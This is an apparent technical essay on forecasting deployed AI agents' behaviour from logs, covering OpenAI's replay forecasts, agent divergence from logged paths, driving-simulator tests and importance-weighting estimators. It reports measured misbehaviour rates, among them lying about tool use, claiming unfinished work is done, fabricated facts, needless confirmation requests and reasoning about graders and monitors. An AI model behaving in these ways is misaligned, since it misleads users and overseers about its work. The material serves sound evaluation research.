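The analogy has limits. Lucas assumed that people choose the best response to their circumstances, while office staff may adapt slowly, carelessly or not at all. Some tasks also reach the agent without a person handling them first. If monitoring software opened the database ticket, the alert would have the same wording whether a person or an agent answered it. The critique matters most where people decide what to delegate, how to word it and whether to check the result.

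METR (2026) ran into such a change in its latest experiment on how much AI tools speed up programmers. It considers the results unreliable, mainly because more developers now refuse to take part rather than work without AI. Their absence probably makes the measured speed-up too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so AI wasn't the only reason developers refused. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure their time on each task. An archive of engineers working through tickets one by one has no examples of this, and an engineer who supervises several agents may well check each of them less.

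### OpenAI's forecasts and what happened

In an OpenAI study, Williams and colleagues ran the fullest test so far of whether past conversations predict a new model's behavior. Each new model wrote the next reply in conversations that users had held with an earlier model. The conversations came from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. A grading model used the same instructions to check both the simulated replies and the real ones after release for 20 kinds of misbehavior, from harassment to lying about the use of tools. The sample left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the results describe consumer chat.

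The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the strongest evidence because the researchers registered them before seeing the outcomes. They registered the first forecasts publicly before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on April 20, 2026, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The final forecasts were therefore not made entirely before the release. For the earlier models, the team reconstructed what the method would have predicted.

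| Misbehavior (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming unfinished work is done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

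The method did best at forecasting lying about tools. The rate tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted almost exactly that increase. The forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search, was 21 times too low and also got the direction of the change wrong. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the public announcement of the study, gives a median error of 1.5-fold across all the forecasts, equivalent to predicting 15 cases, or 6.7, when the true number is 10.

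Williams and colleagues also checked how often the simulation correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall. They compared it with OpenAI's usual test, a set of hard prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Both methods covered nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases. The real rate changed by at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the hard prompts.

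The gap is less impressive case by case. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model passed every prompt, so the test showed no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the hard prompts in seven. Counting smaller changes too, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16. The extremism cases are a fair point against the hard prompts, since a test that every model passes is a poor forecasting tool. But a firm whose hard prompts still catch some failures should expect a smaller advantage from replay.

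Across all 20 kinds of misbehavior and three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which treats a doubling from 1 to 2 the same as one from 100 to 200. Much of this correlation arises because some misbehaviors are common in every model and others are rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for the assumption that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2.

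That assumption of no change was the main baseline in the registered plan, and the simulation did not beat it. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The score gives most weight to common misbehaviors, and fabricated facts alone determined which method had the better average. The registered forecasts had mistakenly listed GPT-5.2's rate for that category as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting the error changed the simulation's average from slightly better than the baseline's to slightly worse, and neither difference was statistically significant.

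The simulation beat the assumption of no change for eight of the 11 kinds of behavior that changed by at least 1.5-fold, but for only three of the nine that changed less. That is useful to a firm, which runs the test to learn about changes. However, a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on whatever changed, and nobody knows before release which kinds those will be. For example, the simulation predicted a fall in calculator hacking and a rise in lying about tools, and a reader of the forecast could not tell that only one of these predictions was right.

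### Changed conversations or a faulty test environment?

Williams and colleagues also ran a check with GPT-5.4's own conversations. The results differ from the forecasts because the conversations are different, and from the real rates because the environment is different.

The environment caused most of the worst errors. The researchers suspect that its main fault was a difference between the software that generated the test replies and the software that serves users, which they say they have since fixed. The two errors can also cancel out. If the change in conversations doubles a forecast and the environment halves it, the forecast will look accurate until somebody fixes the environment. A single accurate forecast is therefore weak evidence that a replay is sound.

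The environment still caused problems with the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the method experimental and says its estimates are sometimes significantly biased. It reports an apparent rise in fabricated facts, but OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations caused false alarms. Any firm that strips names and account numbers from its tickets before replaying them could have the same problem.

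The 2.5-fold error that would remain in a perfect environment is the relevant figure for distribution shift. GPT-5.4's own conversations already reflected any new mix of topics, new uses or changes in how people wrote to it, so this error covers all three together, though we can't tell from it how much each contributed. An error of that size is tolerable when the rate being estimated might be one in a thousand or one in a million.

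However, the measurement covered only days 7 to 21 after GPT-5.4's release. Users had little time to discover what the new model did better or to stop checking its answers, and many had been using a very similar model the week before. The forecast passed a short-term test, which does not address Lucas's warning about the longer term. In its announcement, OpenAI names users' adaptation to a model's new abilities as a major concern for the method.

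Conversations also change while the model stays the same. The rate of a typical misbehavior varied more during one model's life than from one model to the next, though partly because OpenAI updated its standing instructions. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period to get broad coverage, but later concluded that the most recent ones might have worked better. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra on internal coding tasks, the replayed runs contained more reasoning about graders and monitors than in the test for GPT-5.6. OpenAI attributes the increase to a change in the conversations.

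### Conversations that are years out of date

A firm's archive may be much older than OpenAI's. Williams and colleagues tested the effect of age with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users shared in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the final reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The estimated rates of misbehavior differed from the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Predictions based on WildChat of which of two models would misbehave less were right in about 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

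This penalty is surprisingly small, given that the conversations were two or three years old and were held with much weaker models by people who had agreed to publication. Replaying WildChat also elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, although the original conversations contained none. Replaying old conversations can therefore expose a new model's misbehavior if it occurs in response to ordinary requests.

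The result is much weaker for the misbehaviors that matter most in agents. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and singled out six kinds of misbehavior most relevant to work with tools, such as lying about tools and claiming unfinished work is done. The errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the rest. They give an average of only 3.6-fold for misalignment as a whole, so the two figures must be different sorts of average, and a few extreme misses probably account for the larger one. It is still easy to believe that the errors were larger for these six, because few of the sampled conversations would have given a model any reason to use a tool and lie about it. About two thirds had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% were only a greeting.

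### From chat logs to records of human work

A record of human work has more in common with those six categories than with ordinary chat, but it also differs from OpenAI's data. Successive GPT-5 models had similar habits, and their users were already writing to a machine. An engineer's ticket contains requests that one colleague wrote to another, such as "same fix as last time for the Leeds office". People will probably spell out more for an agent, at least at first. The wording of requests in OpenAI's data could change a little with each release, whereas it would change all at once when a firm replaces a person with an agent. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about sudden jumps in what a model can do, and introducing an agent into a job that people have always done is a larger jump than any they studied.

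They also replayed only one reply at a time. In early experiments, simulating more of the conversation didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, but those experiments used chats, where a single reply often completes the work. An agent investigating a database may issue hundreds of commands before it reports back. Even OpenAI's Codex test, which simulated tools, replayed only one turn per task.

For these reasons, a firm shouldn't use the 1.5-fold or 2.5-fold error as the margin of error for its own forecasts. It also has no previous agent's error rate to use as a benchmark, although that simple benchmark was as good as the simulation for GPT-5.4. The firm can't substitute its staff's error rate, because people and agents make different mistakes and the log omits many of the staff mistakes that colleagues caught.

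The procedure does carry over. A firm can write down its forecasts before the launch and grade the agent's work afterwards with the same grading instructions. It can then replay the agent on the first tickets it handled. If the replay differs from what the agent did the first time, the test environment caused the difference. If the two match and the forecast was still wrong, the tasks have changed.

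To learn how people adapt, the firm has to let some of them work with the agent. It could give the agent to a few randomly chosen teams and compare their tasks and reviews with those of the other teams. In the earlier example, this would show that the share of simple tasks had fallen to 75% and that reviewers were catching three in five errors. Neither number appears in records of human work. Lucas thought that people's responses to a policy become predictable only when they understand it and expect it to last, so the pilot teams should work under the rules that the firm means to keep. Staff who expect the agent to be gone in three weeks will keep checking its work as they would a temporary colleague's. The trial also has to run long enough to show how reviewers check the agent's work once they are bored.

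## What happens when the agent departs from the recorded course of events?

OpenAI forecast misbehavior by replaying one reply at a time, so nothing a model wrote could affect what came next. But when an agent works through a whole ticket, each action changes what it sees afterwards, and the log contains only what followed the engineer's actions.

Suppose the payments-database ticket has five steps and the target agent repeats the engineer's first two. At the third step, the engineer read node 3's status, but the agent restarts the machine, which the engineer left running throughout.

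| Step | Engineer's action and the logged response | What would have happened with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks the network name: correct | The same |
| 2 | Checks the listeners: none on node 3 | The same |
| 3 | Reads node 3's status: up for 212 days, memory full | Node 3 restarts with its memory almost empty |
| 4 | Reads the system log: a reporting job used up the memory | The log also shows a backup that the restart cut off halfway |
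| 5 | Restarts the cluster software: clients reconnect | Clients have already reconnected, but the backup is incomplete |

From the third step on, the engineer's column describes events that would not have happened. If the agent asks for node 3's status to check that the restart worked, recorded-response replay returns the stored answer, which says that the node has been up for 212 days and its memory is full. The agent will reasonably infer that the restart failed, and it may try something more drastic, such as cutting the power. A grader would call that reckless, although on a real cluster the agent would have seen a healthy machine and stopped. The replay also hides the damage the agent caused, because the log shows the backup finishing normally.

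The response o to an action a in state s is a draw from P(o | s, a). The log has one such draw for each action the engineer took. After the agent's first different action, the system may be in a state the engineer never reached, and the log has no draws from that state. The refund log lacked coverage for one decision, but in a long task coverage can run out at any step, which then affects every later step.

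Suppose an agent picks the engineer's action 90% of the time at each step, and any other choice takes it permanently off the logged path. The chance that it is still following the log after k steps is 0.9ᵏ, which is 59% after five steps and 0.5% after 50. In a 50-step task, it would reach about 20% of the recorded situations on average. Importance weighting relies on logged runs that the agent could have produced, so it has little usable data in long tasks.

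Some departures are harmless. If the engineer checked the status and then read the system log, an agent that does the two in reverse order changes nothing on the machine, so both stored outputs remain correct.

### The Replay Gap

Testers can measure how quickly agents leave the log, as Gonuguntla (2026) did in *The Replay Gap* for systems that switch between a cheap model and an expensive one partway through a task. Developers often test the switching rule on logs, which assumes that the rest of the recorded run would have stayed the same after a switch.

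Gonuguntla checked this assumption by forking runs partway through. One model worked on a software bug until it finished or ran out of steps. Gonuguntla then recreated the project as it stood 30% and 70% of the way through that run, each time by re-running the recorded commands in a fresh copy. From each point, one branch continued with the other model and a control branch continued with the original model, both starting with the conversation so far. Randomness or a badly rebuilt environment would affect both branches, so only the extra divergence in the first branch is due to the change of model. The rebuilding seems to have worked well, since all but one of the 11,702 re-run commands returned the same success or failure code as in the original run.

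The experiment used two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters, and about 900 runs in six sweeps of 30 tasks each.

| Switch | Fork point | Actions rewritten (control) | Recorded situations still valid (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large | 30% | 94% (67%) | 3% (27%) |
| Small to large | 70% | 75% (49%) | 34% (63%) |
| Large to small | 30% | 90% (23%) | 8% (74%) |
| Large to small | 70% | 61% (16%) | 39% (86%) |

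The share of actions rewritten is the number of edits needed to turn one list of commands into the other, divided by the length of the longer list. A recorded situation counts as valid if it comes before the first difference. After an early swap, the first action differed in 74–77% of branches, compared with 35% and 6% in the matching controls. Later swaps changed less, probably because the first model had already done much of the work.

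These figures somewhat overstate the problem because they compare the exact text of commands, so two different commands that list the same folder count as a departure. But the same flaw affects the controls, and the swaps still diverged more than their controls in all six sweeps and at both fork points.

Gonuguntla also tested whether logs could predict the result of switching to the large model during a task. The method predicts success if the large model solved the same task alone, and failure otherwise. The predictions were right in 97–100% of cases, but only because nearly every run failed. The method missed all three successes and predicted two that never happened. Always predicting failure would have produced three errors instead of five.

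Five cases are too few to show how bad the method is, and two of the three successes were on the same task. Two predictions placed at random among the 356 switches would almost certainly have missed all three successes. One would expect this result if the logs contained no information about the outcome, so it doesn't establish that they are misleading. The forks do show that departures can affect results. In five branches, across three tasks, a swap changed whether the task was solved, while the result didn't change in any of the 359 control branches.

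The models were also very weak by the standards of late 2026. They were small and quantised (stored at reduced numerical precision) to fit on one modest graphics card, and on their own they solved 0–3% of the tasks. Stronger agents might reach the same repair by different routes, in which case their results would diverge less than their actions. However, the two models came from one family, and an agent taking over from an engineer would probably depart from the log even faster.

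### Why did the control runs diverge?

Gonuguntla ran both models at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of one), so a control branch should repeat the original run exactly. But the small model's controls departed from the original run in 90–96% of forks, and the large model's did in 50–53%.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces such differences mainly to how busy the server is. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds. Other users' requests can therefore slightly change the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one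 the model picks, and everything it writes afterward is based on that different token.

A trivial difference can decide whether the task succeeds. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of one model at temperature 0 on a bug in Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens were identical, then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The run that wrote "Let me search" looked in a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole folder and fixed the bug. Across 60,000 runs with three models, divergence typically began within the first 1% of a run, and temperature 0 delayed it only slightly.

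Gonuguntla attributes the difference between the two models' controls to the compressed number formats the server used to run them. The models also differed in size, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

An agent may not follow even its own log, so a firm needs several runs of each task to estimate what the agent does. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each agent ten times on the same 500 tasks, and each agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. They calculate that reliably detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine such runs per agent. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test on business software, also found large differences between runs of one model on the same task, especially when the task involved several applications.

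A log of human work also allows no control branch, because the engineer can't face the same fault again with no memory of having fixed it. So when the agent departs from her log, the firm can't tell how much she would have departed from it herself on another day.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving research has long distinguished two kinds of test. In an open-loop test, the software proposes a plan at each moment, but the car follows the path a human driver recorded. In a closed-loop test, the software's plan moves the car, usually in simulation, and the next view depends on where the car ends up.

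Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, tested four planners on nuPlan, a collection of 1,282 hours of human driving in four cities. They scored each planner on how closely it matched the human's path and on how well it drove in simulation. UrbanDriver, a planner trained to imitate people, scored 0.90 out of 1 for closeness but 0.67 for driving among simulated cars that reacted to it. A simple rule-based planner, which follows its lane and keeps its distance from the car in front, scored only 0.30 for closeness but 0.76 for driving. The simulated cars followed similar rules to that planner, which may have given it an advantage, but it also scored higher than UrbanDriver, 0.73 to 0.68, when the other cars repeated their recorded movements.

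That last version of the test is the driving equivalent of recorded-response replay. It can produce false collisions, because a recorded car doesn't brake for a vehicle that wasn't there when the recording was made.

Researchers have since improved the open-loop measures. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), concludes that distance from the recorded path is limited evidence of safe driving when used alone. NAVSIM, a newer open-loop test, checks whether a four-second plan would cause a collision, leave the road or make too little progress. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the published NAVSIM scores of eight driving systems with their scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test on 220 simulated routes. The rank correlation was 0.90. The paper found no significant correlation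 for the older distance measure among seven systems.

Some systems still changed rank. SafeDrive came third of the eight on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues think its caution led to penalties for driving too slowly, but this is doubtful because the scores they used come from a version of Bench2Drive that reports slow driving separately. Chance may partly explain the drop, since two runs of the same system can differ by about five points and SafeDrive was about seven points behind fourth place.

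NAVSIM's collision measure had a correlation of only 0.45 with the closed-loop score, which could easily be chance with eight systems. All eight scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 for avoiding collisions, so there was little variation to correlate with the closed-loop score. The extremism prompts had a similar problem, because every OpenAI model passed them. Wang and colleagues also compared the measure with overall driving performance rather than closed-loop crashes, so its correlation with crashes might be higher than 0.45.

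A high correlation also doesn't show how well a model will perform. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leading driving models can turn at a junction. On NAVSIM, four models produced successful plans for 86–95% of turns. When the same models drove in three realistic simulators, they passed 9–68% of turns, even though the rule for passing was more lenient. A replay of the human's own drive passed 88–100%.

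Gao and colleagues explain that NAVSIM missed this because it tests only situations on or near the human driver's path, and the model's errors can't move the test away from that path. To measure the effect of small errors, they turned the car four degrees at the entrance to the junction, towards each model's weaker side. This made the models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed. Correcting each plan by the car's heading error, typically less than two degrees, let the models pass about half of the failed turns on which the researchers tried it.

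However, results differ between simulators. The model WA-JEPA passed 68% of turns in one simulator and 9% in another, so none of these rates is a reliable estimate for real roads. The size of the gap between planning and driving is uncertain, but the gap appears in all three simulators.

### Judging a single next action

Testers can still use a log to learn what an agent would do next in a situation that an engineer actually reached. Everything the agent sees up to that point happened, so the record contains no contradictions. If the agent's next command would delete a database, the tester learns that without needing a response from the log. OpenAI's one-reply method tests this next action.

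A tester who adds up an agent's scores on single recorded steps can get a misleading estimate of its success on whole tasks. *GUI-Libra* (2026), a study of agents that operate software through its screens, gives two reasons. The recorded situations differ from those the agent would reach on its own, which often makes the estimate too high. The tester also counts only the recorded action as correct when several might work, which makes the estimate too low.

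Driving models did better in recorded situations than in live ones, but *UItron* (2025), another study of screen-operating agents, found that the same model consistently did better on live tasks than on recorded ones. In the recorded test, one wrong step failed the whole task, while a live agent could notice a mistake and recover. The difference probably depends on how easily a mistake can be undone. An agent that opens the wrong menu can close it, but a car that enters a junction at the wrong angle has only a second or two to correct itself. An agent with permission to delete records or send payments is more like the car, because those actions are hard to undo.

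For short tasks, scoring agents on single steps can at least help to rank them. *OpenCUA* (2025) presents a test of 100 recorded tasks that accepts several correct actions at a step. Agents that scored higher on it also completed more live tasks when limited to 15 steps. This result may not extend to agents allowed hundreds of steps, because they have more chances both to make mistakes and to recover from them.

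### Starting again and forking

A firm can test an agent on a whole task by having it re-execute the task from the start, so that the engineer's approach doesn't influence it. If the working copy is faithful and the firm runs each task several times, the average result is a direct estimate of how useful the agent is on those tasks.

Testers can use forks to answer a narrower question, such as whether restarting node 3 was a mistake. They save the copied cluster after step 2 and run 100 branches in which the agent restarts node 3 and 100 in which it reads the status first. After that, the agent chooses its own actions in every branch. If clients reconnect with no data lost in 65 of the first group and 90 of the second, restarting first lowers the success rate by about 25 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5.6 points. Testers can use the same design to judge what a person's intervention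 would have changed.

This works only if the saved copy of the environment behaves like the original. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, call an environment forkable for the next n steps if any fixed sequence of n actions has the same distribution of results from the restored state as from the original. They ran each candidate software task three times and kept only the 3,472 that behaved consistently.

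Li and colleagues used forks to train a coding agent. At up to four decisions per run, they restored the state, had the model take a different action and continue to the end, and scored the original action by the difference between the two final results:

Â = R(τ) − R(τ̃),

where τ is the original run and τ̃ is the branch. If the decision point is fixed in advance, the expected value of this difference is how much better the original action was than the alternatives the model might have tried. A single pair of runs is a very noisy estimate of it, because each result is just 0 or 1. Training with forks raised the agent's success rate on a standard test from 36.4% to 41.7%, but used 71% more computing time. When ordinary training got the same amount of time, it reached only 36.7%. This suggests that the forks contained real information about which actions had helped.

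A fork has to restore the agent's memory as well as the machine. Otherwise the agent might remember restarting a server that has not been restarted in the restored copy. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes software that saves both together and restores the agent's earlier messages from the record instead of generating them again.

Forking from a log of human work is harder. Few firms save the state of their systems during an incident, so the tester would have to rebuild it by re-running the engineer's commands. If the ticket omits any command, the copy will be wrong. The agent also inherits the engineer's approach. Gonuguntla notes that a model that takes over a run picks up some of its predecessor's style from the conversation. A fork after step 4 of the database ticket therefore measures how well the agent finishes the engineer's diagnosis, and gives little evidence of whether it would have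 made that diagnosis alone.

### Work that cannot be rebuilt

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, point out that restoring a database doesn't undo a shipment or a person's decision. A firm can reconstruct the situation digitally and run different continuations from the same point, but the results are evidence about the model used for the reconstruction. They also warn testers not to use records of people's decisions to infer how those people would have responded to something else.

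For example, in a recorded negotiation, a purchasing clerk asked a supplier for 10% off, the supplier offered 4%, and they settled on 6%. The target agent instead opens by asking for 15% and mentioning a competitor. The log contains no reply to that message, and if the supplier were asked for one now, they would already know how the real negotiation ended. Reusing the recorded 4% offer would look authentic, but it would be a guess at how the supplier would have replied.

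Even in friendly conversations, a different answer can make the next recorded question meaningless. *Ditch the Gold Standard* (2021) examined systems that answer a series of questions about a text. It found that the usual tests, which gave each system the human's earlier answers instead of its own, did not reflect how well the systems did when people talked to them. Using each system's own answers and rewriting the questions that no longer made sense brought the test closer to people's judgements. Similarly, if an agent had offered a customer a single payment, a recorded email asking "And when will the second payment arrive?" would need to be rewritten.

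Markets are a partial exception, because one small participant may hardly affect the rest. *Market Making with Scaled Beta Policies* (2022) replays the recorded orders on a stock exchange while an agent adds its own. If the agent does nothing, the replay is perfect by definition. If it places small orders, the recorded orders that follow are probably still realistic. A large order would have changed what other traders did next, and the recording can't show that. In the simulated market of *ABIDES* (2019), prices moved further when a test agent bought a larger share of the stock on offer. The same reasoning applies in an office, where an agent can treat next week's refund requests as given if it handles only one refund, but not if it handles all of them.

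Many tasks combine systems that a firm can copy with people it can't. In the database incident, the cluster is easy to rebuild, but the agent might ask the finance team whether it may stop their reporting job. A tester can let the agent work in the copy until it needs an answer that the log doesn't contain, then stop the run and grade what the agent has done so far. The tester still has to count the stopped runs in the total. If 30 of 100 runs stop this way and the agent succeeds in 56 of the other 70, its success rate on the finished runs is 80%, but its rate on all 100 tasks could be anywhere from 56% to 86%. The true rate may well be below 80%, since an agent is more likely to ask for help with a difficult task.

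## Can importance weighting correct for the departure?

A tester who can't rebuild a supplier or a finance team still has records of how people's real dealings with them turned out. In some logged tasks, people happened to act as the target agent would have, and importance weighting makes those tasks count for more. It corrected the refund estimate from 89.5% to 67.5%, but each refund request involved only one decision. When a task has many decisions, weighting can still give an unbiased estimate, but it may need exponentially more logs as the number of steps grows.

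### From one decision to a whole task

In the earlier example of 1,000 database tickets, engineers checked the listeners in 800 and restarted the whole cluster in 200. For an agent that would do each half the time, weighting gave a success rate of 65%, assuming the agent would then carry on as the engineers did. Now suppose that after checking the listeners, the engineers read node 3's status 90% of the time and restarted the node at once 10% of the time, while the agent would do each half the time. Each ticket's weight is now the product of the weights for its individual steps.

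| What the engineer did | Tickets | Ended within the hour | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked listeners, then read the status | 720 | 675 | 0.625 × 0.556 = 0.347 | 234 |
| Checked listeners, then restarted node 3 | 80 | 45 | 0.625 × 5 = 3.125 | 141 |
| Restarted the cluster | 200 | 80 | 2.5 | 200 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | | 575 |

The estimate falls to 57.5%, because the agent's second choice is also worse than the engineers'.

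In general, write sₖ for everything on record before step k and aₖ for the action at that step. The probability that a policy π produces a trajectory τ of T steps is

P(τ | π) = P(s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · …

The factors written with P describe the environment, and they are the same whoever does the work. Dividing the target agent's probability by the logging policy's therefore cancels them and leaves

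W(τ) = w₁ · w₂ · … · w_T, where wₖ = π_t(aₖ | sₖ) / π_l(aₖ | sₖ).

The tester doesn't need to know how likely node 3 was to run out of memory, or how likely a supplier was to offer 4%. The estimate is the average of W(τ) · R(τ) over the log. Its expected value is

Σ P(τ | π_l) · W(τ) · R(τ) = Σ P(τ | π_t) · R(τ) = J(π_t),

where the sums run over all trajectories. This works only if the logging policy could have produced every trajectory the agent might produce, so coverage has to hold at every step. The tester also needs the right probabilities for both policies.

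### How quickly the log loses its value

Suppose each step offers two actions. The logging policy picks each action 50% of the time, and the target agent picks the first 90% of the time. A logged step then gets a weight of 1.8 or 0.2. These weights average 1, and their squares average 0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64. Weights multiply across steps, so over 20 such steps the average squared weight is 1.64²⁰, or about 19,800.

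The effective sample size turns this into a number of logs:

ESS = (Σ Wᵢ)² / Σ Wᵢ².

The effective sample size equals the number of logs, N, if all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 if a single log dominates. Because the weights average 1, it is roughly N divided by the average squared weight. With an average squared weight of about 20,000, a million logs of 20 steps are about as informative as 50 runs of the agent itself.

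| Steps | Agent picks the first action 60% of the time | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962,000 | 800,000 | 610,000 |
| 5 | 822,000 | 328,000 | 84,000 |
| 20 | 456,000 | 11,500 | 50 |
| 50 | 141,000 | 14 | fewer than 1 |

The table gives the effective size of a million logs. The web-shopping tasks in Liu and colleagues' study average about 14 steps. At that length, the effective size for the 90% agent would be about 1,000 logs.

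The value disappears because the log rarely contains the agent's usual behavior. The 90% agent takes its preferred action at least 18 times in 68% of its 20-step tasks, but this happens in only about 200 of every million logged tasks. A logged task with the preferred action at all 20 steps has a weight of about 127,000, and a million logged tasks contain about one of these on average.

A smaller log will probably contain none of these runs. About four out of five logs of 1,000 tasks have no run with 18 or more preferred actions, and the weights in those logs average about 0.3 instead of 1. The estimate is usually far too low, and it is unbiased only because occasional estimates above 100% offset the low ones. A tester should check the average weight as well as the effective sample size, because the effective sample size doesn't account for runs missing from the log.

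The effective sample size also doesn't account for the outcomes. For the refund log it is 180 out of 1,000, which overstates how informative the log is, because the largest weights fall on suspicious requests, whose outcomes vary most.

### Reducing the variance

If a task produces scores along the way, each score needs only the weights up to that point, because later actions can't change it. Writing rₖ for the score at step k, the per-decision estimate is

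V̂ = (1/N) · Σᵢ Σₖ (w₁ · … · wₖ) · rₖ.

Weighting each outcome only by the steps up to it is still unbiased and usually less noisy. This is useful for safety because a tester can score a harmful action at the step where it happens. In the 90% example, the average squared weight for harm at step 3 is 4.4, instead of 19,800 for all twenty steps. Harm at step 20 still requires all twenty weights, as does a ticket whose only outcome comes at the end.

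The self-normalised estimate divides by the total weight instead of the number of logs:

V̂ = Σ Wᵢ · Rᵢ / Σ Wᵢ.

The normalised estimate can't go above the best logged score or below the worst, which makes it much more stable, but it is biased towards whatever the log contains. With a single logged run, it equals that run's score, regardless of what the agent would have done. The bias shrinks as the log grows, provided that coverage holds. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) states that the version that normalises at each step is considered the most practical pure weighting method. But *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, states that even this version often has too much variance to be useful.

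Clipping puts a ceiling c on the weights:

V̂ = (1/N) · Σ min(Wᵢ, c) · Rᵢ.

If scores can't be negative, clipping can only lower the expected estimate, and it may lower it a lot. Suppose the 90% agent succeeds at every 20-step task. With weights clipped at 100, its estimated success rate would average 26%.

A doubly robust estimate begins with a prediction and uses the log to correct it. For one decision, write q(x, a) for the predicted outcome of action a in situation x, and v(x) for the average prediction over the agent's own choices. Then

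V̂ = (1/N) · Σ [v(xᵢ) + wᵢ · (rᵢ − q(xᵢ, aᵢ))].

Suppose a model predicts that 90% of routine refunds and 50% of suspicious ones will turn out well, so its estimate for the refund agent is 70%. The 450 logged routine refunds had 22.5 more successes than predicted, which becomes 25 after weighting. The 50 suspicious ones had 5 fewer than predicted, which becomes 50. The net correction is −25 successes per 1,000 requests, which brings the estimate to 67.5% again. Expert labels corrected a cheap grader in the same way.

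The method is called doubly robust because it works if either the probabilities or the predictions are right. In the refund log, perfect predictions would reduce the standard error from about 4.5 points to 3.6. The gain is modest because even a perfect model can't predict which suspicious claims are genuine.

For longer tasks, Jiang and Li work backwards from the last step and apply the correction at each one:

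Dₖ = v(sₖ) + wₖ · (rₖ + Dₖ₊₁ − q(sₖ, aₖ)),

where q now predicts the total score from step k onwards. With known probabilities and predictions fitted on separate data, the result is unbiased however poor the predictions are. On a simulated driving problem of 100 steps, its error was lower than that of pure weighting in all four comparisons. On a sailing problem, self-normalised weighting did equally well in two of four. An extension by Thomas and Brunskill, in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, often reduced the mean squared error by orders of magnitude compared with earlier methods.

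There is a limit to how much better formulas can help. Suppose the tester treats every history as a separate situation, as one must if anything in a conversation might matter later. Jiang and Li proved that the variance of any unbiased estimate from one log is then at least

Σₖ E[(w₁ · … · wₖ₋₁)² · Var(v(sₖ))],

where v(sₖ) is the true expected score from step k, and its variance measures how much the environment's latest response can change it. The squared weights are still there. Predictions can overcome them only if the environment rarely surprises the agent, and an engineer opens a system log precisely because its contents are hard to predict.

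The tester can lower this limit by assuming that different histories lead to the same situation. For example, the tester might assume that once node 3 is running again, it doesn't matter how it got there. The tester can then weight each pair of situation and action by how often the agent would reach it, divided by how often the logging policy did. According to the 2020 survey, these weights have no more variance than the product of the step weights. However, the tester has to estimate them, and they require situations that recur.

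*Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) uses these weights to decide where a log needs new data. The method finds situations and actions that are common for the target agent but rare in the log, then directs a limited number of test runs at them. This improved the estimates in two simulated environments and in a driving study based on recorded traffic. However, the test runs need an environment, and if the firm has a cheap and faithful copy of the real one, it can run the agent there without using the weights.

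### Missing probabilities, free text and hidden reasons

Tickets don't record how likely the engineers were to choose each action, so the tester has to estimate those probabilities from the log, as with the refunds. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, suggests doing this. *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (2018) does it for five forms of weighting in a simulated grid, where the record can include everything that matters to a choice.

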